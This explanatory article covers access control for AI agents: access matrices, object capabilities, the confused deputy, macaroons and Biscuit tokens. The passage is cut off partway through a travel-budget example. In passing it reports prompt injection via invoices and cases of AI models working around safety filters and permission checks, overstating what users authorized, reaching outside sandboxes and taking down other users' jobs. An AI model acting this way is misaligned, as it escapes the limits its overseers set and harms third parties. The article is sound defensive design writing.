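# Cryptographic access control and audit logs for AI agents, and the limits of blockchain-based monitoring

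## Why AI agents hold keys, and how computers decide who may do what

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. The model produces text, and a surrounding program turns some of that text into requests to other services, such as fetching unread mail, saving a file or transferring 400 euros. These services restrict access, so the agent needs credentials, which are pieces of data, such as passwords, access keys or signed tokens, that give their user access to a resource. Cryptographic access control uses mathematical techniques to limit what credentials give access to and to check who is presenting them. An audit log records what someone did with credentials, for later inspection.

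An AI assistant for the owner of a small firm might read the owner's mail, file incoming invoices and pay them. To read the mail, it needs an access token, which the mail provider issues after the owner signs in and approves a list of permissions. The file storage service issues another token. The payment company supplies an API key, a long secret string that a program sends with each request. The assistant needs another API key to call the AI model, and if it runs on a rented server, that server has its own login key, which brings the total to five credentials. Most of these are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, so the payment company's computers cannot distinguish the assistant from a thief who has copied its key.

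Many organizations do not give their agents separate credentials. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) collects industry figures in which only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as identities in their own right. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, and others let them use a human's credentials. If six agents share one key and one of them pays a false invoice, the payment record shows which key was used but not which agent used it, and canceling the key stops all six. The paper also cites an analysis of 27 million "non-human identities" in companies, which found 144 of them for every human one. That count covers programs of every kind, not only AI agents, but agents add to a population that was already hard to track.

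Companies give agents this much access because they benefit from it. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wrote in *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) that a year earlier it would have rejected outright the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine there. Anthropic splits the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have lowered the likelihood, but each added permission increases the possible damage. Anthropic's coding agent used to ask a person to approve each step. Users approved about 93% of the prompts, and looked at them less carefully the more they saw. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so 93% is not an error rate. But approval this routine is a weak safeguard for something like a payment system, which needs limits that a computer enforces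 on every request.

### The access matrix

The standard way of writing such limits down dates from 1971, when the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the access matrix in a paper called *Protection*. The matrix has a row for each subject (a person, program or agent that acts) and a column for each object (a file, mailbox or account that needs protecting). Each cell holds the rights that the subject has over the object. For the small firm it might look like this:

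| | Mailbox | Invoice folder | Payroll folder | Company account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | read, send, delete | read, write | read, write | view, pay, add payee |
| Bookkeeper | none | read, write | read, write | view |
| Assistant | read | read, write | none | view, pay |

If R is the set of all rights, each cell M[s, o] is a subset of R, and the system lets subject s use right r on object o exactly when r ∈ M[s, o]. When the assistant asks to read the payroll folder, the system looks up M[assistant, payroll folder], finds it empty and refuses. When the assistant asks to pay from the company account, the system finds "pay" in the cell and allows the payment, whether or not the invoice is genuine.

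Real systems store only the filled cells of the matrix, because a company with a thousand subjects and a million files would have a billion cells, nearly all of them empty. The filled cells can be grouped by resource or by subject. Grouping them by resource produces access control lists. The payroll folder's list has two entries, one for the owner and one for the bookkeeper, and the storage service checks it after establishing who is asking. Grouping them by subject produces sets of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it in stated ways. The assistant would hold one capability for reading the mailbox, one for the invoice folder and one for the account. It would have none for the payroll folder, so it could not open it.

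The way a system stores the matrix determines which facts are easy to find. With access control lists, an administrator can see who can read the payroll folder by checking one list, whereas with capabilities someone has to trace every copy of the relevant ticket. But the assistant's owner most needs to know what the assistant can reach, and with access control lists, finding that out means searching the list of every resource at every service. Nobody holds all of those lists for an agent with accounts at five companies.

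The matrix also records rights at only one moment. It has no rules for how a right passes from one subject to another, which is where lists and capabilities really differ. Each cell is separate from the others, so no cell can restrict how two rights are combined. For example, the owner is happy for the assistant to read mail and pay invoices, but not to pay whatever an email asks for, and the matrix can't express that restriction.

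### Least privilege and complete mediation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, 1975) sets out design principles for filling in and enforcing such a matrix. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should have only the rights the job requires. In the table, the assistant can pay but cannot add a payee. If the payment company sends money only to payees the owner has entered, the assistant cannot pay a forged invoice from an unknown supplier, even if the invoice fools it. The worst it can still do is overpay a real supplier, and the owner can probably get that money back.

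Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation reads: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because that result becomes outdated when someone's authority changes. Modern tokens are designed to work this way. For example, a mail provider may check the owner's approval once and then issue a token good for one hour. If the owner withdraws approval after five minutes, the token can keep working for the other fifty-five unless the provider checks again at each use.

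Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a 1975 payroll program, which went through the same steps every month. Nobody can list in advance the files an agent will need to "sort out the overdue invoices", because the model picks its steps as it goes. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) points out that each permission makes an agent more useful but also increases the harm its mistakes can do. It is easy to grant everything the agent might need, but then the cell in the matrix no longer limits much.

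### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

Looking up a cell is useless if anyone can pose as the bookkeeper or alter a request in transit. Cryptography addresses both problems, and three of its tools appear in nearly every system that controls or records what agents do.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit of an invoice gives an entirely different one. There are more possible files than hashes, so some files must share a hash, but finding such a pair by brute force would take around 2^128 attempts, far beyond any computer. Someone who noted an invoice's hash on Monday can therefore show on Friday that the file is unchanged. Computing a hash requires no secret, so a hash doesn't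 prove who wrote the file, and comparing hashes won't expose an attacker who can replace both the file and the noted hash.

A message authentication code adds a secret that two parties share. The sender feeds the key k and the message m into a function and attaches the result, called a tag. The receiver, who has the same key, recomputes the tag and compares. A common construction, HMAC, builds the tag from a hash function H:

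HMAC(k, m) = H((k ⊕ a) ‖ H((k ⊕ b) ‖ m))

Here a and b are fixed constants, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and ‖ joins them end to end. The formula hashes twice because, with SHA-256, a single hash of the key followed by the message would let someone who had seen one valid tag compute another for a longer message without learning the key. A matching tag proves that somebody with the key produced this exact message, but not who. If the assistant and the payment company share a key and later disagree about a transfer, the company cannot convince a judge with the tag, since it could have made the tag itself.

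Digital signatures remove that difficulty by using two matching keys, a private key that the signer keeps and a public key that the signer publishes. Signing a message requires the private key, but checking the signature requires only the public key, so anyone can check a signature without being able to forge one. A valid signature proves that a holder of the private key signed this exact message. A certificate links the public key to a name. It is a statement such as "this public key belongs to Example Ltd", signed by an authority the checker already trusts. Neither a signature nor a tag shows that a message is fresh. A signed order to pay 400 euros is still valid if someone sends it again, so payment systems put a unique number or a time in each order and refuse repeats.

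These methods prove facts only about keys and data, so a thief with the private key can produce valid signatures. Otsuka and colleagues describe a further problem specific to AI agents. A credential can verify what an agent is without guaranteeing what it will do, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. Many copies of one agent can also run at once, and a key does not identify a particular copy unless it is tied to particular hardware.

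### How agents come to misuse access

An agent with valid credentials can do harm by mistake. A researcher at Anthropic asked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to end one evaluation job. The model took down all similar evaluations, including other users', despite specific warnings to be careful. A credential that could stop only the researcher's own jobs would have protected the other users' evaluations even if the model had made the same mistake.

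Someone else can also steer the agent through prompt injection, which means placing text where the agent will read it in order to change what it does. This works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no reliable marker between them. An invoice, for example, can include a line addressed to the assistant instead of the bookkeeper. If the assistant obeys, the token is genuine, the signature verifies, and the cell in the matrix permits the payment, so these checks don't stop the attack. Developers are training models to resist. In the system card (a report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos 5.1 from September 2026, Anthropic called it the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of such attacks. This robustness makes a successful attack less likely, but a payment key that cannot pay strangers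 prevents those payments even if the agent is fooled.

An agent may also take access that its task did not grant, without anyone prompting it to. Anthropic's internal monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized, and very rarely starting further agents with permission checks switched off. It did this to finish the user's task. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs of the model), which could still mean almost a hundred cases in a million completions.

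Some events fit none of these descriptions neatly. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to third parties' real systems. All four happened during security tests from one outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet. The models had no permission from the systems' owners, but humans had first mistakenly given them a false account of where they were.

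The cause of a bad payment matters less to the design of credentials than one might expect, because the payment company receives the same valid request whether the assistant made a mistake, was deceived by a forged invoice or took a key without permission. A tight limit on the key caps the loss in each case.

### How often models reach for what they were not given

Anthropic has measured unsanctioned access by putting models in deliberately weakened sandboxes. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results of one such evaluation, with more than 1,800 scenarios. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials, files or other material from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. The figure was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, which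 Anthropic released on November 9, 2026.

A separate test, Siren, measures both whether a model reaches outside its boundary and what it does next. It gives the model a routine software task in one of 26 weakened environments, with something helpful, such as a credential, just beyond the boundary. According to Faisal, the newest models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed in only 0.6% to 1.6%, down from 25.8% for Mythos 5. Reaching outside still puts keys at risk, because an agent that has opened a file of passwords has probably copied them into its working text, from where they can leak.

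None of these percentages estimates how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because the Siren scenarios are tempting by design and the models ran without the safeguards of the released products. The low figures may also make the newer models look better than they are. In Anthropic's general behavioral audit, a separate exercise, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts showed signs that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a choice, against 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this changes the model's behavior. Some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% might therefore be caution under observation, and nobody outside Anthropic can say how much.

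In Siren, naming the type of sandbox and listing six rules about its boundary made the models 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside it. Combining the rules with a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on actions before they run brought the rate down to between 0% and 3.7%. The test cannot support Faisal's conclusion that clear rules are more effective than any technical barrier, because its designers deliberately weakened the barriers. Keeping a credential out of a model's reach prevents the model from using it even if the model ignores the rules.

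Anthropic could investigate the security incidents because it had kept the transcripts. It first searched roughly 141,000 of them and found three incidents. In August, staff assembling material for an outside evaluator found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Outsiders have to trust Anthropic that the collection is complete and unaltered.

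Engineers who give an agent keys therefore need to know what it can reach with them, and what anyone can later show about its actions to a person who does not trust whoever keeps the records.

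## Capabilities: permissions that are held and passed on

Capabilities are five years older than the access matrix. Dennis and Van Horn described them in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), a paper about computers that run many people's programs at once and must keep each program out of the others' memory. They gave every running computation a numbered list of capabilities, called the C-list. Each entry points to an object, most often a segment (a block of stored words), and states what the computation may do with it: R for reading, RW for reading and writing, X for running it as a program. Each entry also shows whether the computation owns the object. An owner can delete a segment and grant or deny others access to it.

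A program refers to a segment by its position in the program's C-list. For example, [3, 20] refers to word 20 of the segment in entry 3. If the list has five entries, the program can't refer to a sixth segment. In a system that uses file names, however, any program can request the payroll folder, and the system must decide whether to allow it. Programs can change their C-lists only through instructions carried out by the supervisor, the trusted core of the system, so they can't write new entries themselves.

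### Four ways to get a reference

The object-capability model extends this idea from memory to everything a program can use. An object is a piece of code together with the references it holds, and a reference both identifies another object and permits sending it messages. Files, payment accounts and running programs are all objects, and they can affect each other only through messages. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, lists four ways in which an object can come to hold a reference. In the small firm they might look like this:

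- Initial conditions: the reference exists from the start. The owner sets up the assistant with a reference to the invoice folder.
- Parenthood: an object that creates another object receives the only reference to it. If the assistant creates a summary file, no other program can open the file until the assistant passes the reference on.
- Endowment: the creator gives the new object references that the creator already holds. The assistant starts a helper program to find the total on one invoice and gives it that invoice and nothing else.
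- Introduction: an object with references to two others sends one of them a reference to the other. The assistant sends the bookkeeping program a reference to the summary file.

These rules limit what a program can ever reach. If each object is a dot and each reference is an arrow, two objects are connected when a chain of arrows joins them, whichever way the arrows point. A new object starts connected to its creator, and its first arrows lead only to objects that the creator could already reach. An introduction adds an arrow between two objects that were already connected through the introducer. Dropping a reference only removes an arrow. Since no single step joins two unconnected groups, no sequence of steps does either. Miller summarizes this as "only connectivity begets connectivity." If the invoice helper and the payroll folder start in separate groups, no bug in the helper and no instruction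 hidden in an invoice can connect them. If a few objects connect two groups, whether one group can reach the other depends on how those objects behave, so an engineer can concentrate on checking them.

The guarantee holds only if programs have no other route to each other. C++ breaks it by letting a program turn a number into a pointer, and ordinary Java breaks it by letting objects exchange references through global variables. The rules also don't restrict plain data. As Miller points out, a program that can work out a number has that number, whether it is 7 or somebody's private key. Passwords and API keys are also plain data, so a program can pass them on anywhere it can send text.

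### The confused deputy

The best-known argument for capabilities comes from an accident in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Hardy describes it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), with some details changed. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded which language features people used, in a file called (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, Tymshare had given the compiler a license to write to any file in the compiler's home directory, SYSX, which also contained the billing records, (SYSX)BILL.

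One customer learned the name (SYSX)BILL and entered it as the file for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open that file for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a license for SYSX. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

It is hard to say which part to repair. The compiler could refuse names in SYSX, but some users had legitimate reasons to write there, and the directory didn't exist when the programmers wrote that code. It could refuse only the name (SYSX)BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler for each new one. The code for debugging output had been correct until Tymshare added the license. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its license, and no way to specify which it was using for a given file. It was therefore a confused deputy, a program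 that misapplies its own authority while acting for someone else. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

An AI agent can fail in the same way. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security company Semgrep, predicts that agents will multiply confused deputies "at superhuman rates". Suppose the firm's owner lets the assistant work under the owner's account, with access to every file, and asks it to answer the morning's mail. One message, apparently from a supplier, asks for a document and gives the name of the payroll file. The assistant passes that name to the storage service, which returns the file because the owner may read it, and the assistant attaches it to the reply. As at Tymshare, the outsider supplied only a name, and the deputy's authority gave access to the file.

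The agent is harder to fix than the compiler because a language model has no separate parts for handling the owner's request and the supplier's message. The compiler had one piece of code for statistics and another for debugging output, so a programmer could give each a different authority.

### Ambient authority

Both accidents depend on what Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call ambient authority, authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user." The compiler named a file without choosing which permission to use, and the system checked whether any of the compiler's permissions allowed the request.

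*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) illustrates the alternative with two Unix commands that each copy one file to another, "cp foo.txt bar.txt" and "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt". In the first, cp receives the file names as text and has to open the files itself, so it needs access to every file the user might name. In the second, the shell (the program that reads the user's commands) opens both files and hands cat two file descriptors, which are numbers that refer to open files. Those descriptors are all the access cat needs, although ordinary Unix still lets it use everything else in the user's account.

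If every request had to carry its own capability, the Tymshare compiler would hold one for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to pass on, and typing its name would do nothing. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* show how to do this on Unix, using a small launcher program that opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler.

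For the mail assistant, the owner would supply a reference to the invoice folder, and the storage service would accept only requests that included a reference. The supplier's message could still mention the payroll file, but the assistant would have no reference to open it with. That protection disappears if the assistant also holds a payroll capability for another job. Miller and colleagues warn that even without ambient authority, a program that tries all its capabilities until one works can become a confused deputy. The program has to keep track of what each capability is for, which is hard for a language model reading a stranger's email. It is safer to start a separate helper for each job and give it only the references for that job. Capability systems make this easy because each running program has its own set of rights, whereas systems based on access control lists usually assign rights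 to whole user accounts.

### Can anyone take a capability back or keep it from spreading?

Critics have raised three objections to capabilities: that they are just another way of storing the access matrix, that nobody can revoke them, and that nobody can stop holders from passing them around. Miller and colleagues call all three myths. They argue that the critics have a different thing in mind, a key that anyone can copy and give to anyone else, and they compare the models by seven properties:

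| Property | Access control lists in practice | Capabilities as copyable keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a resource always conveys the right to use it | no | no | yes |
| Programs can create new subjects | no | yes | yes |
| Each subject manages its own set of rights | no | yes | yes |
| A request must select the right it uses | no | yes | yes |
| Resources can hold rights themselves | unspecified | no | yes |
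| Passing on a right requires a connection to the recipient | unspecified | no | yes |
| The model covers newly created resources | yes | yes | yes |

The API keys and bearer tokens that agents use today belong mostly in the middle column, where Miller and colleagues concede the objections about revocation and spreading. Their replies to those objections therefore apply to agents only when a trusted program or operating system keeps the agent from handling copyable keys directly.

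They answer the first objection by saying that the matrix leaves out how rights may change. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved that the two approaches differ. They designed a small programming language with two alternative sets of rules. Under the access-control rules, the system checks each attempt to write to a memory location, while under the capability rules it prevents a program from obtaining a write reference that it may not use. The access-control rules permit every step that the capability rules permit, as well as some that they forbid. For example, a program that stores a forbidden reference without writing through it runs under the access-control rules but stops under the capability rules.

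In 1974, Redell described a way to make access through a capability revocable. Instead of giving the assistant a direct reference to the invoice folder, the owner's program creates two linked objects, a forwarder F and a switch R. It gives F to the assistant and keeps R. The assistant can use F as if it were the folder, because messages to F go through R to the folder. When the owner turns R off, messages stop getting through. If the assistant has lent its access to a helper, the helper loses it too, because the assistant could only lend F. Strictly speaking, nobody has revoked a capability, since the assistant still holds F, but F no longer gives access to the folder.

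A simple forwarder can leak direct references. If the assistant asks the folder for invoice 17 and receives a direct reference to that file, the reference keeps working after the owner turns R off. Miller's solution is a membrane, which puts every reference that crosses it, in either direction, behind its own forwarder and connects all the forwarders to one switch. Plain data passes through unwrapped, because a program that has read an invoice can keep a copy of the text even after its references stop working.

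Forwarders also make auditing harder. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which is what a program can do directly, from authority, which includes the effects it can cause through other programs. A security officer who lists everyone with permission to use the folder will find R but not the assistant, even though the assistant reads invoices all day. The assistant is missing from the list because the owner followed good practice and restricted it. A program with no permission can also learn what is in a file if another program reads the file and sends it a copy. Anyone who wants to know what an agent can do therefore has to check the programs between the agent and the resource as well as the list of grants.

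The objection about spreading goes back to Boebert, who in 1984 described an attack on a system with a secret level and a public level. A program at the public level stores its capability for writing to a public file in that file as data. A program at the secret level can read public files, so it picks up the capability and uses it to write secrets into the public file. Miller and colleagues accept that this works wherever capabilities can travel as ordinary data. But most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so the secret program can read the public file's text without receiving any capability. An object also needs a reference to the recipient before it can pass anything on.

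The same rule lets someone run a program they don't trust. Miller and Shapiro give the example of a customer who buys a calculator program and worries that it will send financial data back to its maker. The maker supplies only the code, and a trusted loader starts it with the references the customer chooses. If none of those references leads outside, the calculator has no direct way to send the data out. It could still leak data through side effects such as timing, which their argument doesn't cover. The customer would have no such assurance if the maker ran the calculator on its own server, and many tools AI agents call run on their providers' servers.

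USENIX Security, a leading conference, rejected the paper, according to Miller's (2003) mailing-list post *Notice of New Thread*. Frantz (2015), in a mailing-list post that borrows the paper's title, *Capability Myths Demolished*, quotes Jerry Leichter's complaint that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering objections with extensions to the capability model. That seems unfair in the case of the forwarder, which consists of ordinary objects and needs no new feature. The complaint is stronger for someone whose services issue copyable tokens, because the paper's replies require a different kind of system.

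### Capsicum and seL4

*Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) adds capabilities to FreeBSD, an existing version of Unix, which has included them since release 9.0. A program first opens the files and connections it needs, then switches itself into capability mode. It then can't open files by their global names or contact other programs by number, and neither it nor any program it starts can leave that mode. It works with the file descriptors it already holds or later receives, each of which can carry a mask of about 60 rights. When a program derives a new capability from an old one, the new one can't have more rights. Signed tokens can be narrowed in the same way across a network.

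Existing programs needed only small changes to use Capsicum. Confining tcpdump, a network analysis tool with a history of security flaws, took about ten lines of code, and confining the Chromium browser took about 100. Another way of isolating Chromium's parts took 22,000. Capsicum's system calls ran a few percent slower than ordinary ones, and the compression program gzip took a fixed 2.4 milliseconds longer. But someone has to work out in advance what a program will need, which is easier for gzip than for an AI agent.

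Capsicum's protection depends on FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, having no serious bugs. seL4 is a much smaller kernel that controls access through capabilities. According to *The seL4 verification project*, the research group Trustworthy Systems completed in 2009 a mathematical proof that seL4's source code implements its specification. Later proofs show that a program cannot change data (integrity) or learn information (confidentiality) without authorization. The seL4 project explains integrity with the example of a car, where an attack on the entertainment system cannot compromise the controller that has access to the brakes.

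The proofs cover some processors more fully than others. Heiser (2026) expected the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm chips by the middle of 2026, and the seL4 project has since announced that Proofcraft, a verification company, finished it. Heiser also points out that the compiler can still introduce errors into a program whose source code has been proved correct. Trustworthy Systems ruled out such errors for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V by proving that the compiled program matches the source code.

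All of these proofs rest on stated assumptions. According to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, no verified configuration covers startup or the hardware that controls devices' access to memory. Programs can also leak information through timing, because each memory access leaves traces in shared hardware such as the cache. Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, reported that in June 2026 researchers were still working on a proof that seL4 can prevent these leaks.

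### Two capabilities in the same hands

Even on a fully verified kernel, the firm's assistant would hold one capability for reading mail and another for paying from the company account, and the kernel would correctly allow it to use both. If a convincing email led the assistant to pay a false invoice, the assistant would be using each capability as its terms permit.

Rajani and colleagues proved that this weakness is general. They start from a precise definition. A program is free of confused deputy attacks if, for every memory location r that an attacker wants to change, at least one of two conditions holds:

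1. r ends up with the same content whatever the attacker does.
2. The attacker could have written that content to r directly, without the deputy.

The Tymshare compiler fails both conditions, and capabilities fix it because the attacker can't supply a reference to the billing file. They don't fix a deputy whose only step is to copy r′ into r, where the attacker may write to r′ but not to r. The attacker can put 42 into r′, and the deputy will copy it into r. Both conditions fail again, although the deputy rightly holds both references and nobody passed it a forbidden one. The assistant is in much the same position, because anyone can write to the owner's mailbox by sending an email, and the assistant makes payments based on what it finds there.

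Capabilities prevent every confused deputy attack if neither the deputy's code nor its initial memory contains a reference that the attacker wants to misuse. Rajani and colleagues admit that this condition makes their language useless for almost all practical purposes. An assistant that pays invoices can't meet it, because it needs access to the account it pays from.

Their alternative is provenance tracking, in which the system labels each value with the least trusted source that influenced it and refuses to write a value with a low label to a protected location. A more limited version follows only direct copying, so it misses a deputy that writes 41 or 42 depending on a yes-or-no value set by the attacker. The full version also follows such choices and prevents all the attacks in their language, but it requires more computation while the program runs.

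Full tracking works poorly for language models because any word a model produces may depend on anything it has read. Once the assistant opened a stranger's email, the system would have to treat everything the assistant wrote afterward as coming from the stranger, and it would block payments for genuine invoices as well as false ones. Rajani and colleagues allow exceptions called endorsements. For example, a compiler's bill may legitimately depend on the size of the customer's program, so the operator can exempt that calculation. For the assistant, an endorsement could be a fixed rule about payees and amounts, or the owner's approval of each payment. Owner approval works only if the owner keeps reading the requests after approving them has become routine.

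## Signed tokens whose permissions can only shrink

FreeBSD and seL4 can protect capabilities because one kernel controls every program on the machine. The firm's assistant uses services that run on other companies' computers, and no kernel controls all of them. A capability that crosses a network has to travel as data, and anyone who sees that data can copy it. A cryptographic tag or signature on a list of rights can stop others from forging or altering the list, but not from copying it.

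If the assistant starts a helper program to pay one paper supplier and gives it its own token, the helper can pay everyone the assistant can pay. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) compares three ways to give the helper less authority. The assistant can keep the token and forward the helper's requests, but then every payment has to pass through the assistant. It can ask the payment company for a weaker token, which takes an extra request each time. Or it can make the weaker token itself, without contacting anyone. Deriving a weaker token from a stronger one is called narrowing, or "attenuation" in the technical literature.

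### How a macaroon works

Birgisson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed macaroons so that any holder can narrow them. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions (the paper calls them caveats) and one tag. To make one, the payment company picks a secret root key K and an identifier id that lets it find K again later. It computes a starting tag and then one more tag for each restriction c₁, c₂ and so on:

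s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

Each tag is the key for computing the next one, and the finished macaroon contains only the last. Say the payment company gives the assistant a macaroon with the identifier 7f3a and three restrictions:

- c₁: account = company account
- c₂: amount ≤ 500 euros
- c₃: date ≤ 31 December 2026

The company computes s₀ = HMAC(K, 7f3a), s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁), s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂) and s₃ = HMAC(s₂, c₃). The assistant receives the identifier, the three restrictions and s₃.

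To limit the helper to one supplier, the assistant adds a fourth restriction, c₄: payee = Northside Paper. It computes s₄ = HMAC(s₃, c₄) and gives the helper the identifier, all four restrictions and s₄, but not s₃. Adding the restriction takes one HMAC calculation and doesn't require K.

When the helper asks to pay Northside Paper 320 euros, the payment company looks up K, recomputes the tags from s₀ to s₄, and compares the result with the tag it received. It then checks the request against every restriction and pays only if all of them hold, so adding a restriction can never expand the token's permissions. If the helper appends "amount ≤ 5,000 euros", a payment of 3,000 euros still fails c₂.

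If the helper tries to delete c₂, the company will expect the tag HMAC(HMAC(s₁, c₃), c₄) for the remaining c₁, c₃ and c₄. The helper can't compute that tag without s₁, and it has only s₄. Recovering s₁ from s₄ would mean working out the key of an HMAC from its output, which is infeasible. Changing "500" to "5,000" in c₂ fails for the same reason. The assistant can't delete c₂ either, because it has only s₃. It can still use its own macaroon without c₄, since c₄ was meant for the helper.

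*Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally defined security for such schemes and analyzed several constructions. On the server that Birgisson and colleagues used, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, against 458 for a signature with the widely used RSA method. Their Python prototype added a restriction in about 55 microseconds and verified a macaroon in about 96. This is fast enough for a program to make a new macaroon for each request and let it expire within seconds. Macaroons are bearer tokens, so a thief can use a stolen one, but only within its restrictions.

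A macaroon can still gain power without anyone altering it if the service adds new operations. Birgisson and colleagues describe a storage service that at first offers only reading and later adds deletion. A macaroon issued before then might not restrict operations, because reading was the only one, so it would permit deletion after the upgrade. They suggest that the service refuse deletions by default and allow them only for newly issued macaroons.

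### Restrictions that another service must confirm

The payment company can check an amount or a date itself. It can't check whether the firm's owner approved a payment in an app that it has never dealt with. For conditions like that, Birgisson and colleagues designed third-party restrictions. The assistant could add one to the helper's macaroon like this:

1. The assistant picks a random key r. It encrypts r together with the condition "the owner approves paying Northside Paper 320 euros", so that only the approval app can read them.
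2. It encrypts r a second time, using the macaroon's current tag s₄ as the key. The payment company can recompute s₄, so it will be able to recover r.
3. It adds both encrypted pieces to the macaroon as a fifth restriction, computes s₅ and gives the result to the helper.
4. The helper sends the first piece to the approval app, which decrypts it and asks the owner. If the owner agrees, the app issues a second macaroon with r as its root key. The app can add restrictions of its own, such as an expiry time five minutes away.
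5. The helper sends both macaroons to the payment company, which recovers r and verifies the second macaroon in the same way as the first.

Before sending the macaroon and the approval, the helper hashes their tags together. This ties the approval to that one macaroon, so a dishonest service that receives both can't reuse the approval elsewhere. Birgisson and colleagues add that the encryption must itself detect tampering, a requirement that López-Alt's proofs revealed.

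The payment company needs no agreement with the approval app and doesn't learn what the app checked. The same method works for login services, services that check whether a token has been revoked, and auditing. For auditing, a macaroon can require confirmation from a logging service, which can record the request before issuing the confirmation. The helper can't pay without it.

### Checking a token without the secret

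To verify a macaroon, a service needs K, and anyone with K can also make a macaroon with no restrictions. This isn't a problem when the payment company issues the macaroon and is the only one to check it, but if the firm wants one token to work at five companies, each of them could forge tokens for the other four. *Agent Delegation Chain* (Asor, 2026) gives this as a reason to build chains for agents from digital signatures instead. Birgisson and colleagues concede the weakness and outline a public-key version.

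Biscuit is a token format that uses signatures in this way. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts the open-source project, lists version 6.0.0 from June 2025. A Biscuit token is a list of blocks. The issuer writes block 0, which grants the rights, and signs it with its permanent private key sk₀. It also generates a temporary key pair, puts the public key pk₁ into the signed block, and sends the private key sk₁ along with the token. Whoever holds the token can use sk₁ to sign another block, which contains the next public key pk₂, and then replace sk₁ in the token with sk₂. Leaving out a short code for the type of signature, block i with content dᵢ has the signature

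σᵢ = sign(skᵢ, dᵢ ‖ pkᵢ₊₁)

A service that knows only the issuer's public key pk₀ can check the whole chain. It verifies block 0 with pk₀, finds pk₁ inside, uses that to verify block 1, and continues to the end. Finally, it checks that the private key in the token matches the last public key. Someone who receives a token with blocks 0 to 3 cannot remove block 2, because that would require sk₂, which the program that added block 2 left out of the token it passed on. A holder can seal a token by replacing the last private key with a final signature, after which nobody can add blocks.

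In an example from Biscuit's documentation, a token grants rights to several files, including the rights to read and write file 1 and to read file 2. Its holder adds a block that allows only reading file 1, which increases the token's size from 249 to 385 bytes. The service then accepts a request to read file 1 but refuses requests to write to it or to read file 2.

Blocks can contain statements of rights as well as restrictions, so a holder could add a block granting itself the right to read file 2. According to Biscuit's specification, the service ignores such grants by default, because it looks for rights only in block 0 and in its own data. But if a third party signs the added block, the new rights count if the service's rules name that party's public key as trusted. Whether a Biscuit token's permissions can only shrink therefore depends on each service's rules.

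Other signed chains may leave the stronger tokens usable. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a format in which an agent can derive a narrower token offline and any service with the root issuer's public key can check it. Niyikiza presented it to the group that maintains OAuth, the widely used framework through which people approve a program's access to their accounts. On the group's mailing list, Neil (2026) objected that earlier tokens in the chain remain valid after an agent derives a new one, and asked what would stop the last agent from using one of them. Macaroons and Biscuit prevent this by withholding the earlier tag or private key. A signed chain can prevent it with proof of possession, in which each agent must show that it controls the private key tied to its token. As far as Neil could tell, the draft required this only for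 the last token.

### A travel budget passed from agent to agent

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, September 2026), from the research labs of the consulting company Accenture, shows how narrowing a token's permissions might work between agents from different providers. Its example is a person in Los Angeles who wants a holiday in Paris for two.

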